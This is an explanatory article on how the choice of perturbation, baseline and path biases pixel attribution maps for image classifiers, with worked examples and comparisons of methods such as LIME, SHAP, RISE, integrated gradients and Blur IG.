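# How the choice of perturbation biases pixel attribution maps

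## What a pixel attribution measures and why it needs altered images

Pixel attribution explains an image model's output for a single image by giving each pixel or region a number for how much it raised or lowered that output. Colouring each pixel by its number produces an attribution map, also called a saliency map or heatmap. Researchers use these maps to check whether a model relies on the object in a photograph or on something incidental, such as the background. Most attribution methods run the model on the image and on altered versions of it, then derive the numbers from the differences in output, so the numbers depend on how the method alters the image.

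### What a classifier outputs and what a map shows

An image classifier takes an array of pixel values and returns one score per class. For models trained on ImageNet, the labelled photograph collection behind most experiments in this field, that means 1,000 scores. The softmax function then turns the scores $S_c$ into probabilities that sum to one:

$$P_c = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_k \exp S_k}$$

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) gives an example in which Google's Inception network assigned one photograph probabilities of 0.32 for "electric guitar", 0.24 for "acoustic guitar" and 0.21 for "Labrador".

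An attribution method can track a class's score or its probability, which also depends on the scores of other classes. If two classes have scores of 2 and 1, the first has a probability of 0.73. If covering part of the image lowers the second score to −1 and leaves the first at 2, the first class's probability rises to 0.95. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used scores for this reason when they searched for images that a network rates as typical of a class.

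According to *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020), a large positive attribution means that the pixel strongly increased the output, and a value near zero means that it had no influence. Attributions therefore describe the model rather than the scene. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) gives the example of a photograph of a car on a road. If the classifier used the road to predict "car", a map that highlights the road is correct, even though a person would have pointed at the car.

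Such maps can change what people think of a model. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 pictures in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. Of 27 people who looked at its predictions, 10 trusted it. After they also saw attribution maps, 3 trusted it, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible feature rose from 12 to 25.

### Compared with what?

How much an image region matters depends on what might have been there instead, such as a black rectangle, a blur, or a plausible stretch of lawn. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), drawing on social-science research, holds that people likewise explain an event relative to some other event that did not occur. For example, "Because she was hot" is a good explanation of why Elizabeth opened the door rather than leaving it closed, but a poor explanation of why she opened it rather than turning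 on the air conditioning, since being hot would be just as good a reason to do either.

Deleting pixels without putting anything in their place is harder than deleting a word from a sentence, which still leaves a sequence of words. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) point out in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* that a convolutional network cannot accept an image with a hole in it, because it slides filters across a continuous grid of pixels. Most other models also need all their input features to make a prediction, as Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) note in *Explaining by Removing*, a survey of 26 explanation methods that work by removing features.

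Missingness is the state of a feature being absent from the input, and images can only imitate it. The baseline is the reference image, or distribution of images, that represents this absence. Any baseline may carry a meaning of its own. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* gives the example of a medical model that takes blood sugar as an input, where a value of zero means a dying patient rather than an unknown value. Black pixels have the same problem because many objects are black. Schlegel and Hänsch (2026), in *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, raise a similar concern about flood detection from satellite radar, where replacement values can have a physical meaning and a standard grey square may distort the attribution map.

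### The main methods

**Occlusion** is the simplest. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, that probability fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the top prediction became "tennis ball". The review *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) gives a formula equivalent to

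$$R_i = f(x) - f(x \odot M_i)$$

where $f$ is the model's output, $x$ the image and $\odot$ pixel-by-pixel multiplication. $M_i$ is a mask, an array of values from 0 to 1 for how much of each pixel to keep; here it is 0 inside patch $i$ and 1 elsewhere. Multiplying by zero looks like deletion, but zero is a colour too. It is black for raw pixel values, and the average colour of the training images for models whose inputs are centred on that average.

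**LIME**, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, comes from Ribeiro and colleagues and hides many regions at once. It divides the image into superpixels, which are groups of neighbouring, similar pixels that the method treats as one feature. It greys out random sets of superpixels, records the model's output each time, and fits a linear function to the results:

$$f \approx b + \sum_s w_s z_s$$

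with $z_s = 1$ if superpixel $s$ is visible and 0 if it is grey. The fitted weight $w_s$ is the attribution. Altered images close to the original count for more in the fit, by a factor $\exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is the distance between the two images and $\sigma$ sets how fast the weight falls off. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) lists the default settings as 50 superpixels and 1,000 samples, out of $2^{50}$, or about a million billion, possible sets.

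**Shapley values** come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a payout among players. For images the players are regions, and $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the regions in the set $S$ are visible. With $n$ regions in the full set $N$, region $i$ receives

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

This is the average gain in output from adding region $i$, taken over every order in which the regions could appear. Suppose an image has two regions, a dog's head and its body, and the output is 0 with both hidden, 0.6 with only the head visible, 0.1 with only the body visible and 0.9 with both visible. The head's score is the average of 0.6 and 0.8, which is 0.7, and the body's is 0.2. The two scores add up to 0.9. Suppose a different filler over the head raises the output for the body alone to 0.4 and the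 other three outputs stay the same. The head's score falls to 0.55 and the body's rises to 0.35, although neither the photograph nor the model has changed.

**SHAP** applies this idea to machine-learning models. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proved that Shapley values are the only additive attributions with three properties: they add up to the model's output, absent features receive nothing, and a feature's attribution never falls if the model changes so that the feature contributes as much as before or more. The proof takes $v$ as given. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, observe that $v$ depends on how a region is hidden, which can be done in different ways, so one model and one image can have many sets of Shapley values.

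Lundberg and Lee define $v(S)$ as the model's expected output given the visible features. This requires conditional replacement, which draws the hidden pixels to fit the visible ones and is hard to compute. Kernel SHAP, the practical version, uses marginal replacement by default, which draws the hidden pixels without regard to the visible ones. It then estimates the attributions with a weighted linear regression much like LIME's.

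**RISE**, or randomized input sampling for explanation, is the method of Petsiuk and colleagues. It starts from a coarse grid of 7 by 7 cells and sets each cell to 0 or 1 with equal probability. It enlarges the grid to the size of the image with smooth transitions, shifts it by a random amount and multiplies the image by the result. The attribution of pixel $p$ over $N$ such masks is

$$A(p) \approx \frac{1}{N\,\mathbb{E}[M]} \sum_{i=1}^{N} f(x \odot M_i)\, M_i(p)$$

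or roughly the average output when that pixel is visible. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for one network and 8,000 for another. Because the formula contains no subtraction, a pixel with no bearing on the output receives the average output over all masked images and not zero, and only differences within the map are informative.

**Gradient maps** use no filler. Simonyan and colleagues approximated the class score near the image by a linear function and took its slope at each pixel, keeping the largest magnitude across the colour channels. This requires only one backward pass through the network. The textbook-style *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) still describes a bright pixel as one where a small change would most change the prediction. The method therefore compares the image with others almost identical to it. In some cases this makes the gradient a poor guide to contribution,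 because a network can depend heavily on a feature yet barely respond to a slight change in it. Path methods, such as integrated gradients, address this by adding up gradients along a path from a baseline to the image.

### The perturbation space

*Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality* (Pihlgren and Främling, 2024) breaks perturbation methods down into a common pipeline. The Pomeranian photograph, scaled to 224 by 224 pixels, would pass through it as follows.

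1. *Segment.* Cut the image into regions, say a 7 by 7 grid of squares 32 pixels wide. Single pixels would be too small, because altering one of them seldom affects the prediction.
2. *Sample.* Decide which squares to hide in each altered image. Hiding them one at a time takes 49 images. Every possible combination would take $2^{49}$, more than 500 trillion, so methods that hide several squares together try only a small fraction of the combinations.
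3. *Replace.* Fill the hidden squares, for instance with the average colour of the training images.
4. *Predict.* Run the classifier on each altered image and record its output for "Pomeranian".
5. *Attribute.* Turn the list of hidden squares and outputs into one number per square, by subtraction, averaging or regression.

The perturbation space is the set of altered images that a method may show the model, with the probability of each. Three choices determine it: the regions the image is segmented into, the replacement rule for filling in removed pixels, and the sampling rule (or, for a path method, the path).

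| Method | Replacement | Regions | Altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Grey | Sliding square | One position at a time |
| LIME | Grey | Superpixels | Random sets, weighted by closeness to the original |
| Kernel SHAP | Values from other data | Usually superpixels | Sets of regions, weighted to yield Shapley values |
| RISE | Fading towards zero | Soft cells of a shifted grid | Random, each cell kept with probability 0.5 |
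| Gradient map | None | Single pixels | Infinitesimal changes to the original |

These are the usual settings, and users can change most of them. Published descriptions of them also differ. Ribeiro and colleagues describe LIME as turning hidden superpixels grey, while Lundberg and Lee describe it as replacing them with an average of neighbouring pixels.

The usual tests of attribution maps also require choosing what a removed pixel looks like. The Deletion and Insertion scores, which Petsiuk and colleagues introduced, are computed by removing pixels from an image, or adding them back, in the order a map ranks them, and recording the model's output along the way.

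### A changed question or an artifact

Two maps of the same image, made with the same model and method but different perturbations, can disagree without either being wrong, because they explain different changes in the model's output. Attributions with a black baseline account for the difference between the output on the photograph and the output on a black image, while those with a blurred baseline account for the difference between the output on the photograph and the output on its blurred copy. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes ways to interpret Shapley values as contrastive statements of this sort. *The Explanation Game* (2019) concludes that the person who wants the explanation should choose the reference deliberately rather than leave it as an implementation detail.

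Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, tested this idea by training a small network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, a chaotic system of three variables whose equations are known. They used the equations to derive the correct explanation for each family of methods, and it differed between gradients, methods with a built-in reference and methods with a user-chosen baseline. Three variables are far fewer than 50,000 pixels, but the result shows that maps can legitimately disagree even when the truth is available.

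In other cases the altered images make the model behave in ways it does not on real ones. A photograph with grey squares cut out of it is out-of-distribution, meaning that it is unlike the images the model was trained on, so training has done little to constrain the model's output for it. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that a classifier shown an oval piece of a photograph on a plain canvas may confidently report a balloon because of the outline of the cut. Jain and colleagues use the term missingness bias for systematic errors in a model's predictions caused by the way missing regions are imitated. When such errors affect an attribution map, they leave an artifact, a pattern that the perturbation produced and that does not reflect the model's use of the original image.

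If the probability of "Pomeranian" falls from 0.9 to 0.2 when a grey square covers the dog's face, the face may not account for the whole fall of 0.7, because the square also adds something new to the image. We can't tell from the size of the fall how much each change contributed. One check is to place the same square over a patch of empty background. A similar fall there would suggest that the square itself was responsible.

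Experiments have found that the choice of perturbation can change what an attribution measures and can also produce artifacts. A single change of filler can affect both. Switching from black to blur changes what the image is compared with and also removes the sharp edges the network may have been responding to.

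## How the baseline enters an attribution score

Integrated gradients, the best-known path method, averages the model's gradients over images interpolated between the baseline and the input, then multiplies each pixel's average by the difference between the pixel's value and its baseline value. A pixel that matches the baseline therefore gets a score of zero, however much the model relies on it.

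In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced integrated gradients to correct a fault in gradient maps. Their example is the function $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat after that. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so a gradient map assigns $x$ no attribution, even though going from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1. Similarly, as a photograph fades in from black, an image network's score for the correct class may climb early and then level off, which is called saturation.

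### The formula

For an image $x$ and a baseline $x'$, pixel $i$ receives

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The expression $x' + \alpha(x - x')$ blends the two images, giving the baseline at $\alpha = 0$ and the photograph at $\alpha = 1$. With a black baseline, the blends in between are darkened copies of the photograph. The derivative is the slope of the model's output as pixel $i$ of the blend gets brighter, and the integral averages that slope over all the blends. The attribution is this average slope multiplied by the factor in front, which is the difference between the pixel's values in the photograph and the baseline. In the one-variable example with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the average slope is 0.5. The difference is 2, so $x$ receives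 an attribution of 1.

In practice, a program approximates the integral with a sum over evenly spaced blends of the baseline and the image. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 blends are usually enough to come within 5% of the integral.

The method has a property called completeness:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = f(x) - f(x')$$

The attributions add up to the difference between the output for the photograph and the output for the baseline. This property, called completeness, follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus and holds for every baseline. If the sum is far from the difference, the program used too few blends. But completeness fixes only the total, which changes with the baseline.

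Sundararajan and colleagues recommended a black image as the baseline for object recognition, though they noted that an image of random noise would also work. The model's score for a black image is usually close to zero, so the attributions add up to roughly its score for the photograph. People also readily accept black as an absence of objects.

### A three-pixel example

Take an image of three pixels with brightness $(0, 0.5, 1)$, where 0 is black and 1 is white, and a model with the score

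$$f(x) = 3(1 - x_1) + x_3$$

The score rises by 3 as the first pixel goes from white to black, does not depend on the second pixel, and rises by 1 as the third goes from black to white. For this image, the score is 4. Because the slopes are $-3$, 0 and 1 everywhere, the integral gives each pixel an attribution equal to its slope times its change from the baseline.

| Baseline | Score of the baseline | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Sum |
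|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0, 0, 0) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| White (1, 1, 1) | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Mid-grey (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 2 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 |

Every row satisfies completeness. The third pixel ranks as most important with a black baseline, and the first does with a white or grey one. The black baseline gives the first pixel zero because the pixel is already black and so doesn't differ from the baseline, even though its darkness supplies three of the four points. The second pixel also gets zero, but because the model ignores it, so a reader can't tell from the map which of these two pixels the model uses.

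The baseline can also change the sign of an attribution. If the score had an additional term, $x_2$, the model would use the middle pixel, and that pixel's attribution would be 0.5 with a black baseline, $-0.5$ with a white one and 0 with mid-grey. A mid-grey baseline therefore hides the contribution of mid-grey pixels, just as black and white baselines hide those of black and white pixels.

### What each kind of baseline assumes

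The same thing happens with real photographs. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* applied integrated gradients to Inception V4, which classifies more than 80% of ImageNet validation photographs correctly. With a black baseline, the map for a correctly classified killer whale left out the black parts of the animal. Likewise, in the blood-sugar example, a baseline of zero would give no attribution to a blood-sugar level of zero, even though that level would be fatal.

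Giving black pixels no credit would be right if black always meant that a feature was missing. In photographs it doesn't, because whales, tyres and cats can also be black. Any other single colour has the same problem, so the article looked at four alternatives to a single-colour baseline.

The maximum-distance baseline gives every pixel the permitted value farthest from its own, so no pixel matches its baseline. In the three-pixel example, the baseline is white for the first pixel and black for the third, and the attributions are $(3, 0, 1)$, which add up to the full score of 4. A baseline is meant to contain no information, but on a photograph this one resembles a harsh negative, in which the object's outlines can still be visible.

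A blurred copy of the photograph is closer to what people mean by missing detail. Blurring replaces each pixel with an average of its surroundings, so a pixel in the middle of a smooth area hardly changes and gets little credit, while edges and fine texture get more. The other two alternatives use noise. A uniform baseline draws each pixel at random from the whole permitted range, and a Gaussian one adds random noise to the photograph's own values. With either, some pixels will fall close to their original values by chance and lose their credit.

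| Baseline | Built-in assumption | Typical artifact |
|---|---|---|
| Constant colour | That colour means absence | Parts of the object in that colour disappear |
| Maximum distance | The opposite value means absence | The comparison image still contains the object's structure |
| Blurred | Fine detail is what can be absent | Smooth areas lose credit to edges and texture |
| Uniform noise | A missing pixel could have any value, regardless of its neighbours | Random gaps and speckle |
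| Gaussian noise | A missing pixel has a value near its own | Random gaps; a weak comparison when the noise is small |

The article's pictures come from four photographs, and it did not name a best baseline. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026), a larger comparison, tested twelve baselines on two networks, EVA-02 and ResNet101. It also found no baseline that was best in general, and the effects depended on the network. On one of its measures, where higher is better, uniform noise scored 0.618 for EVA-02, the best of the twelve. For ResNet101 it scored 0.455, below all five constant-colour baselines, which ranged from 0.482 to 0.492.

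*Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) proposes that, instead of being a set colour, the baseline should lie among the kind of data the model was trained on, at a point where the model is undecided between classes. In a test on artificial data with two features, a baseline inside the data produced only positive attributions, while one outside the data produced both positive and negative ones. A suitable baseline is easy to find with two features but much harder to find, or to recognise as natural, among images with tens of thousands of pixels.

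### Averaging over many baselines

If every single baseline hides some pixels, one response is to use many and average the results. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) introduced expected gradients, which does this with a distribution $D$ of baselines, normally the training images:

$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D,\ \alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

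For each sample, the program picks a random training image as the baseline and a random $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, blends the baseline with the photograph in that proportion, and computes the gradient of the model's output at the blended image. It multiplies the gradient by the difference between the photograph and the baseline, then averages over all the samples. The attributions add up to the model's output for the photograph minus its average output over the baselines.

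In the three-pixel example, baselines with values spread evenly between 0 and 1 give $(1.5, 0, 0.5)$ on average, the same as the mid-grey baseline, because the score is linear. With the additional term $x_2$, the middle pixel would still get zero, since its positive and negative differences cancel. Averaging therefore removes the special treatment of black, but in a model close to linear it also reduces the credit given to pixels near the average value.

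For other models, averaging the attributions from several baselines is different from using the average image as the baseline. Suppose a pixel adds 1 to the score when it is black or white and 0 when it is mid-grey, and that it is mid-grey in this photograph. Its attribution is $-1$ against a black baseline and $-1$ against a white one, so the average is $-1$, but its attribution against the average of the two baselines, which is mid-grey, is 0. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, proved that averaging the attributions, rather than the baselines, yields Shapley values under marginal replacement.

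The DeepSHAP paper also measures how a black baseline affects the attribution of dark pixels. DeepSHAP passes differences from a baseline back through the layers of a network and averages over many baselines. The experiment used a small network with 75.56% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel colour images in ten classes. The paper explains three pictures of dark objects, a plane, a horse and an ostrich, first with an all-black baseline and then with 1,000 random training images as baselines. It then sorts the pixels into ten bands of brightness and adds up the attribution in each band.

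The many dark pixels received little attribution with the black baseline but a large share with the training images. Chen and colleagues saw the same pattern with integrated gradients and with IME, a method that estimates Shapley values by sampling. They published the result as histograms without a summary number, so it shows the direction of the bias but not its size. They also picked pictures in which the dark pixels plainly belonged to the object. For a pale object on a dark background, the black baseline would suppress attribution to the background, which might make the map look better.

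Averaging over baselines requires more computation. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* used 500 samples per image and found that expected gradients needed more samples than integrated gradients before its attributions added up correctly. The extra computation matters most when developers compute attributions throughout training to steer what a model learns. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) found that such training was about 130 times slower using expected gradients with 32 reference samples than using a method that needs only one gradient, enough to turn several days into several months. *FRInGe* (2026) still lists averaging over baselines, building sets of them, and weighting the candidates as the main ways to make attributions less dependent on any one baseline.

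### The link to SmoothGrad

SmoothGrad is an older technique for cleaning up speckled maps. It adds random noise to the photograph several times, computes a map each time and averages them. Expected gradients with a Gaussian baseline turns out to be nearly the same procedure. If the baseline is the photograph plus noise, $x' = x + \varepsilon$, then the difference $x_i - x'_i$ is $-\varepsilon_i$ and each sample contributes

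$$-\varepsilon_i\,\frac{\partial f\bigl(x + (1 - \alpha)\varepsilon\bigr)}{\partial x_i}$$

The version of SmoothGrad that multiplies gradients by pixel values has instead

$$(x_i + \varepsilon_i)\,\frac{\partial f(x + \varepsilon)}{\partial x_i}$$

SmoothGrad and expected gradients both take gradients at noisy copies of the photograph, but SmoothGrad always uses the full noise, while expected gradients uses a random fraction of it. SmoothGrad also multiplies the gradient by the pixel value, while expected gradients multiplies it by the pixel's difference from the baseline. In the three-pixel example, with noise that averages to zero and no cutoff at black or white, expected gradients gives $(0, 0, 0)$ because the baselines average to the image itself. SmoothGrad gives $(0, 0, 1)$, the same as integrated gradients with a black baseline, because multiplying by the pixel value amounts to measuring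 distance from black, even though the user never chose a baseline.

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* suggests that this connection explains why such maps look smooth. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar, so a network can rely on one and ignore the rest. Independent noise breaks this similarity and spreads the attribution across the neighbours. If so, part of the smoothness comes from the noise and may hide the model's greater reliance on particular pixels.

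### Baselines computed from the model

Choi, Duplessis and Belongie (2024), in *Unlearning-based Neural Interpretations*, argue that any fixed recipe for a baseline adds an assumption that the model does not contain. They tested this on ImageNet-C, a collection of ImageNet photographs with standard corruptions, by matching each baseline with the corruption it should handle worst:

- **Colour.** On photographs with altered brightness or saturation, a black baseline missed dark features such as the hull of a boat and the top of a boot.
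- **Blur.** On blurred photographs, a blurred baseline produced over-smooth maps without meaningful features. The photograph and its baseline had become too similar.
- **Noise.** On noisy photographs, a noise baseline gave very different scores to adjacent pixels of the same object.

The results are example images, so they do not show how often the failures occur, but they agree with what the factor $x_i - x'_i$ predicts.

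Their remedy, UNI, computes a separate baseline for each photograph and model:

1. Change the model's weights by one step in the direction that most increases its error on this photograph. The altered model has partly "unlearned" the image.
2. Search for a small change to the photograph that makes the original model respond as the altered model does to the unchanged photograph. The search takes ten steps.
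3. Use the changed photograph as the baseline and run integrated gradients from it with 15 blends.

A good path should lead from less evidence to more, so the model's confidence should rise steadily along it. Choi and colleagues measured this with a rank correlation, which equals 1 if confidence never falls. On ResNet-18, the correlation was 0.97 with UNI and 0.69 with ordinary integrated gradients. On ViT-B-16, a vision transformer, it was 0.89 and 0.71. They also used MuFidelity, which correlates the attributions of random groups of pixels with the change in output when those pixels are replaced. All the MuFidelity scores were low. UNI had the highest on most networks, but Guided IG, which uses a different path, beat it on ConvNeXt-Tiny by 0.18 to 0.16.

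UNI keeps the factor $x_i - x'_i$, so a pixel that the search does not change still receives zero. The search also fixes the length of the change to the whole image at 0.25, which is about 0.0006 per colour value if spread evenly over a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. Such a small, optimised change produces something close to an adversarial example, an image altered almost invisibly to change a model's answer. Sundararajan and colleagues warned against such baselines in 2017 because the attributions can reflect how the baseline was constructed rather than what is in the photograph. Choi and colleagues would answer that a baseline should reflect the model's own sensitivities. But such a baseline no longer represents an absence that a person could recognise. UNI also still depends on outside assumptions, despite the claim that it removes them all, because its users must choose the step size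 and the length of the change.

*Towards credible visual model interpretation with path attribution* (2023) also computes a baseline, starting from a blurred copy of the image, but requires every pixel to differ from the original by at least a set amount. This prevents pixels from receiving zero attribution merely because they match the baseline, though the minimum difference becomes another setting to choose.

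### How the path adds noise

A straight blend is only one way to get from the baseline to the photograph. For any smooth path $\gamma(\alpha)$ between the two, the attribution is

$$A_i = \int_0^1 \partial_i f\bigl(\gamma(\alpha)\bigr)\;\gamma_i'(\alpha)\;d\alpha$$

where $\partial_i f$ is the slope of the output for pixel $i$ and $\gamma_i'$ is the rate at which the path changes that pixel.

Sundararajan and colleagues give an example in which the path alone determines how the credit is split. The function is $\min(x_1, x_2)$, the baseline is $(0, 0)$ and the input is $(1, 3)$. On the straight path, $x_1$ is always the smaller, so it receives the whole increase of 1. If $x_1$ changes first and $x_2$ second, the output rises only when $x_2$ changes, so $x_2$ receives the whole increase. Averaging over both orders, as Shapley values do, gives each one half. Sundararajan and colleagues thought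 it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one of these answers.

Every path method covered in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) satisfies completeness, so completeness is no reason to prefer one path over another. The usual argument for the straight line is symmetry. Sundararajan and colleagues proved that it is the only path that always gives equal credit to two inputs that play the same role in the function and have equal values. In *Attribution in Scale and Space* (2020), Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan objected that this condition ignores where a pixel is, and so makes sense mainly for data without a spatial layout.

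On photographs, the straight path from the baseline to the image also adds noise to the attributions. In *Guided Integrated Gradients*, Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues found that the gradients of individual pixels were about ten times larger than the slope of the output along the path. In one of their examples, the output hardly changed after the first 30% of the path, while the gradients stayed large. The excess gradients cancel when summed over all pixels, but not at each pixel, because gradients at different steps are similar and their errors add up. As a result, irrelevant parts of the background appear in the map.

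Guided IG, a method by Kapishnikov and colleagues, changes the order in which pixels fade in. At each step it selects the 10% of unfinished pixels with the smallest gradients and moves only those towards their final values. The aim is to move pixels with large gradients later, once those gradients have shrunk. They tested it on 10,000 round trips from 200 photographs through random images and back. Each trip has a reverse that cancels it, so they took the correct attribution for a round trip to be zero. The squared error of Guided IG was between a fifth and just over a quarter of that of integrated gradients, depending on the network.

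They also tried both methods with three baselines and measured how well the maps picked out regions that people had marked. On this measure 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Images | Method | Black | Black and white, averaged | Two random images, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Integrated gradients | 0.655 | 0.667 | 0.689 |
| ImageNet | Guided IG | 0.712 | 0.738 | 0.722 |
| Open Images | Integrated gradients | 0.557 | 0.572 | 0.600 |
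| Open Images | Guided IG | 0.630 | 0.625 | 0.607 |
| Retina scans | Integrated gradients | 0.833 | 0.824 | 0.791 |
| Retina scans | Guided IG | 0.619 | 0.544 | 0.510 |
| Retina scans | Guided IG with 20 anchors | 0.863 | 0.850 | 0.792 |

Random baselines raised integrated gradients' scores on everyday photographs but lowered them on retina scans, likely because a black baseline gives zero attribution to the black surround of a scan. The plain form of Guided IG did badly on the scans and recovered only with anchors, points where its path must return to the straight line. These scores measure agreement with people, not faithfulness to the model. On Open Images, a simple edge detector that does not use the model scored 0.606, higher than any of the three versions of integrated gradients.

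### Blurring as a path

Xu and colleagues replaced the fade from black with a gradual sharpening. Their method, Blur IG, starts from a heavily blurred copy and follows the output as detail returns:

$$\mathrm{BlurIG}_i(x) = \int_{\infty}^{0} \frac{\partial f(L_\alpha)}{\partial L_{\alpha,i}}\,\frac{\partial L_{\alpha,i}}{\partial \alpha}\,d\alpha$$

where $L_\alpha$ is the photograph blurred by an amount $\alpha$. They chose blurring because it destroys structure without creating any. As blur increases, no new bright or dark spots appear and existing ones do not get stronger. A fade to black can strengthen dark spots, and a fade to noise can create new ones. In their comparison, integrated gradients with a noise baseline marked spurious areas away from the object in a photograph of a starfish.

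In another of their examples, the model correctly classified a container as eggnog. Only Blur IG highlighted the packaging label, while integrated gradients and a third method highlighted the top. Xu and colleagues then found that the model classified similar containers without the label as water jugs, which supports the Blur IG map.

Blur IG no longer contains $x_i - x'_i$, but the second factor in its integral has a similar effect. This factor is proportional to how far a pixel differs from its immediate surroundings, so it is close to zero inside a smooth area until the blur is wide enough to reach the edges. Blur IG therefore favours edges instead of depending on colour. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) saw this in their tests for *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, where Blur IG concentrated on the outlines of objects. The guarantee about new structure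 also covers only the images, not the model's response to them. Choi and colleagues found that the confidence of ViT-B-16 rose much less steadily along the blur path (correlation 0.27) than along the straight one (0.71).

### Newer paths and what they leave unsolved

Kim and colleagues also go from coarse to fine, but without blurring. They use singular value decomposition to break the difference between photograph and baseline into simple patterns, then add the strongest patterns first. They scored each map by its Insertion score minus its Deletion score. On ImageNet with ResNet-18, their method reached 0.342, against 0.312 for Blur IG, 0.251 for Guided IG and 0.159 for integrated gradients. It took 1.21 seconds per image instead of 1.05. On photographs of pet breeds with the same type of network, Blur IG scored higher, by 0.546 to 0.521. Kim and colleagues say that their mathematical argument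 justifies the order of the patterns but does not prove that the maps are faithful to the model.

Other proposals fit the path to the model or the data. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) measures the distance between images by how much the model's output changes from one to the other, so the shortest path avoids abrupt changes in output. It contrasts this with Denoising Diffusion Path, which uses an image generator to keep the blends close to the training images. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) samples along the path, aiming for the stability of expected gradients with less computation.

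Changing the path can still leave pixels that match the baseline with no credit. In Guided IG, a black pixel with a black baseline starts at its final value, so it never changes and always receives zero. Sampling along a straight path also gives it zero, because the pixel is black in every blend. A path can temporarily brighten the pixel, for example by adding patterns one by one, and this may give it some credit if the model's slope changes along the way. In the three-pixel example the slope is constant, so the first pixel receives $-3$ times its net change in brightness, which is zero on every path when the baseline is black.

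## Shifted inputs and the meaning of the reference point

A computer can store black as 0, −1 or any other number, and a programmer can convert a network from one scale to another without changing its predictions. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, used such conversions to test attribution methods. The original and converted networks give the same output for every picture, so a difference between their attribution maps can't come from their predictions.

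### Two networks with the same outputs

Each neuron in a network's first layer computes a weighted sum $z = w^\top x + b$, where $w$ holds the neuron's weights and $b$ is a constant called the bias. Suppose a programmer adds the same fixed image $m$ to every input and changes each bias to $b' = b - w^\top m$. Then

$$w^\top (x + m) + b' = w^\top x + b$$

The first layer passes on the same values as before, so the final output stays the same. The two networks differ only in their first-layer biases.

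Kindermans and colleagues call a method input invariant if its maps respond to a transformation of the input only as far as the model does. Here the model does not respond at all, so the map should stay the same. Let $f$ be the original network and $g$ the converted one, so that $g(x + m) = f(x)$ for every image. A small change to one pixel then has the same effect on both outputs:

$$\frac{\partial g}{\partial x_i}(x + m) = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x)$$

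Plain gradient maps are therefore input invariant. Gradient-times-input, which multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value, is not:

$$(x_i + m_i)\,\frac{\partial g}{\partial x_i}(x + m) = x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x) + m_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x)$$

The extra term at the end depends on the shift, which has no effect on the prediction.

In the three-pixel example, with brightness $(0, 0.5, 1)$ and score $3(1 - x_1) + x_3$, gradient-times-input gives $(0, 0, 1)$. Subtracting 0.5 from each pixel turns the image into $(-0.5, 0, 0.5)$, and correcting the bias turns the score into $2 - 3x_1 + x_3$. The score for the image is still 4, but gradient-times-input now gives $(1.5, 0, 0.5)$, so the most important pixel is the first instead of the third. These numbers match those from integrated gradients with a mid-grey baseline because the new scale stores mid-grey as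 zero.

### The MNIST experiments

Kindermans and colleagues ran the test on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, with two versions of a network that had three layers of 1,024 neurons. One version took pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0. Both classified 98.3% of the digits correctly. MNIST digits are white on black, so the background is zero on the original scale and gradient-times-input can mark only the strokes. On the shifted scale, pure white is zero, so the method can mark only the background and the grey edges of the strokes.

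They then repeated the test with a patterned shift, adding a picture of a checkered box to every digit.

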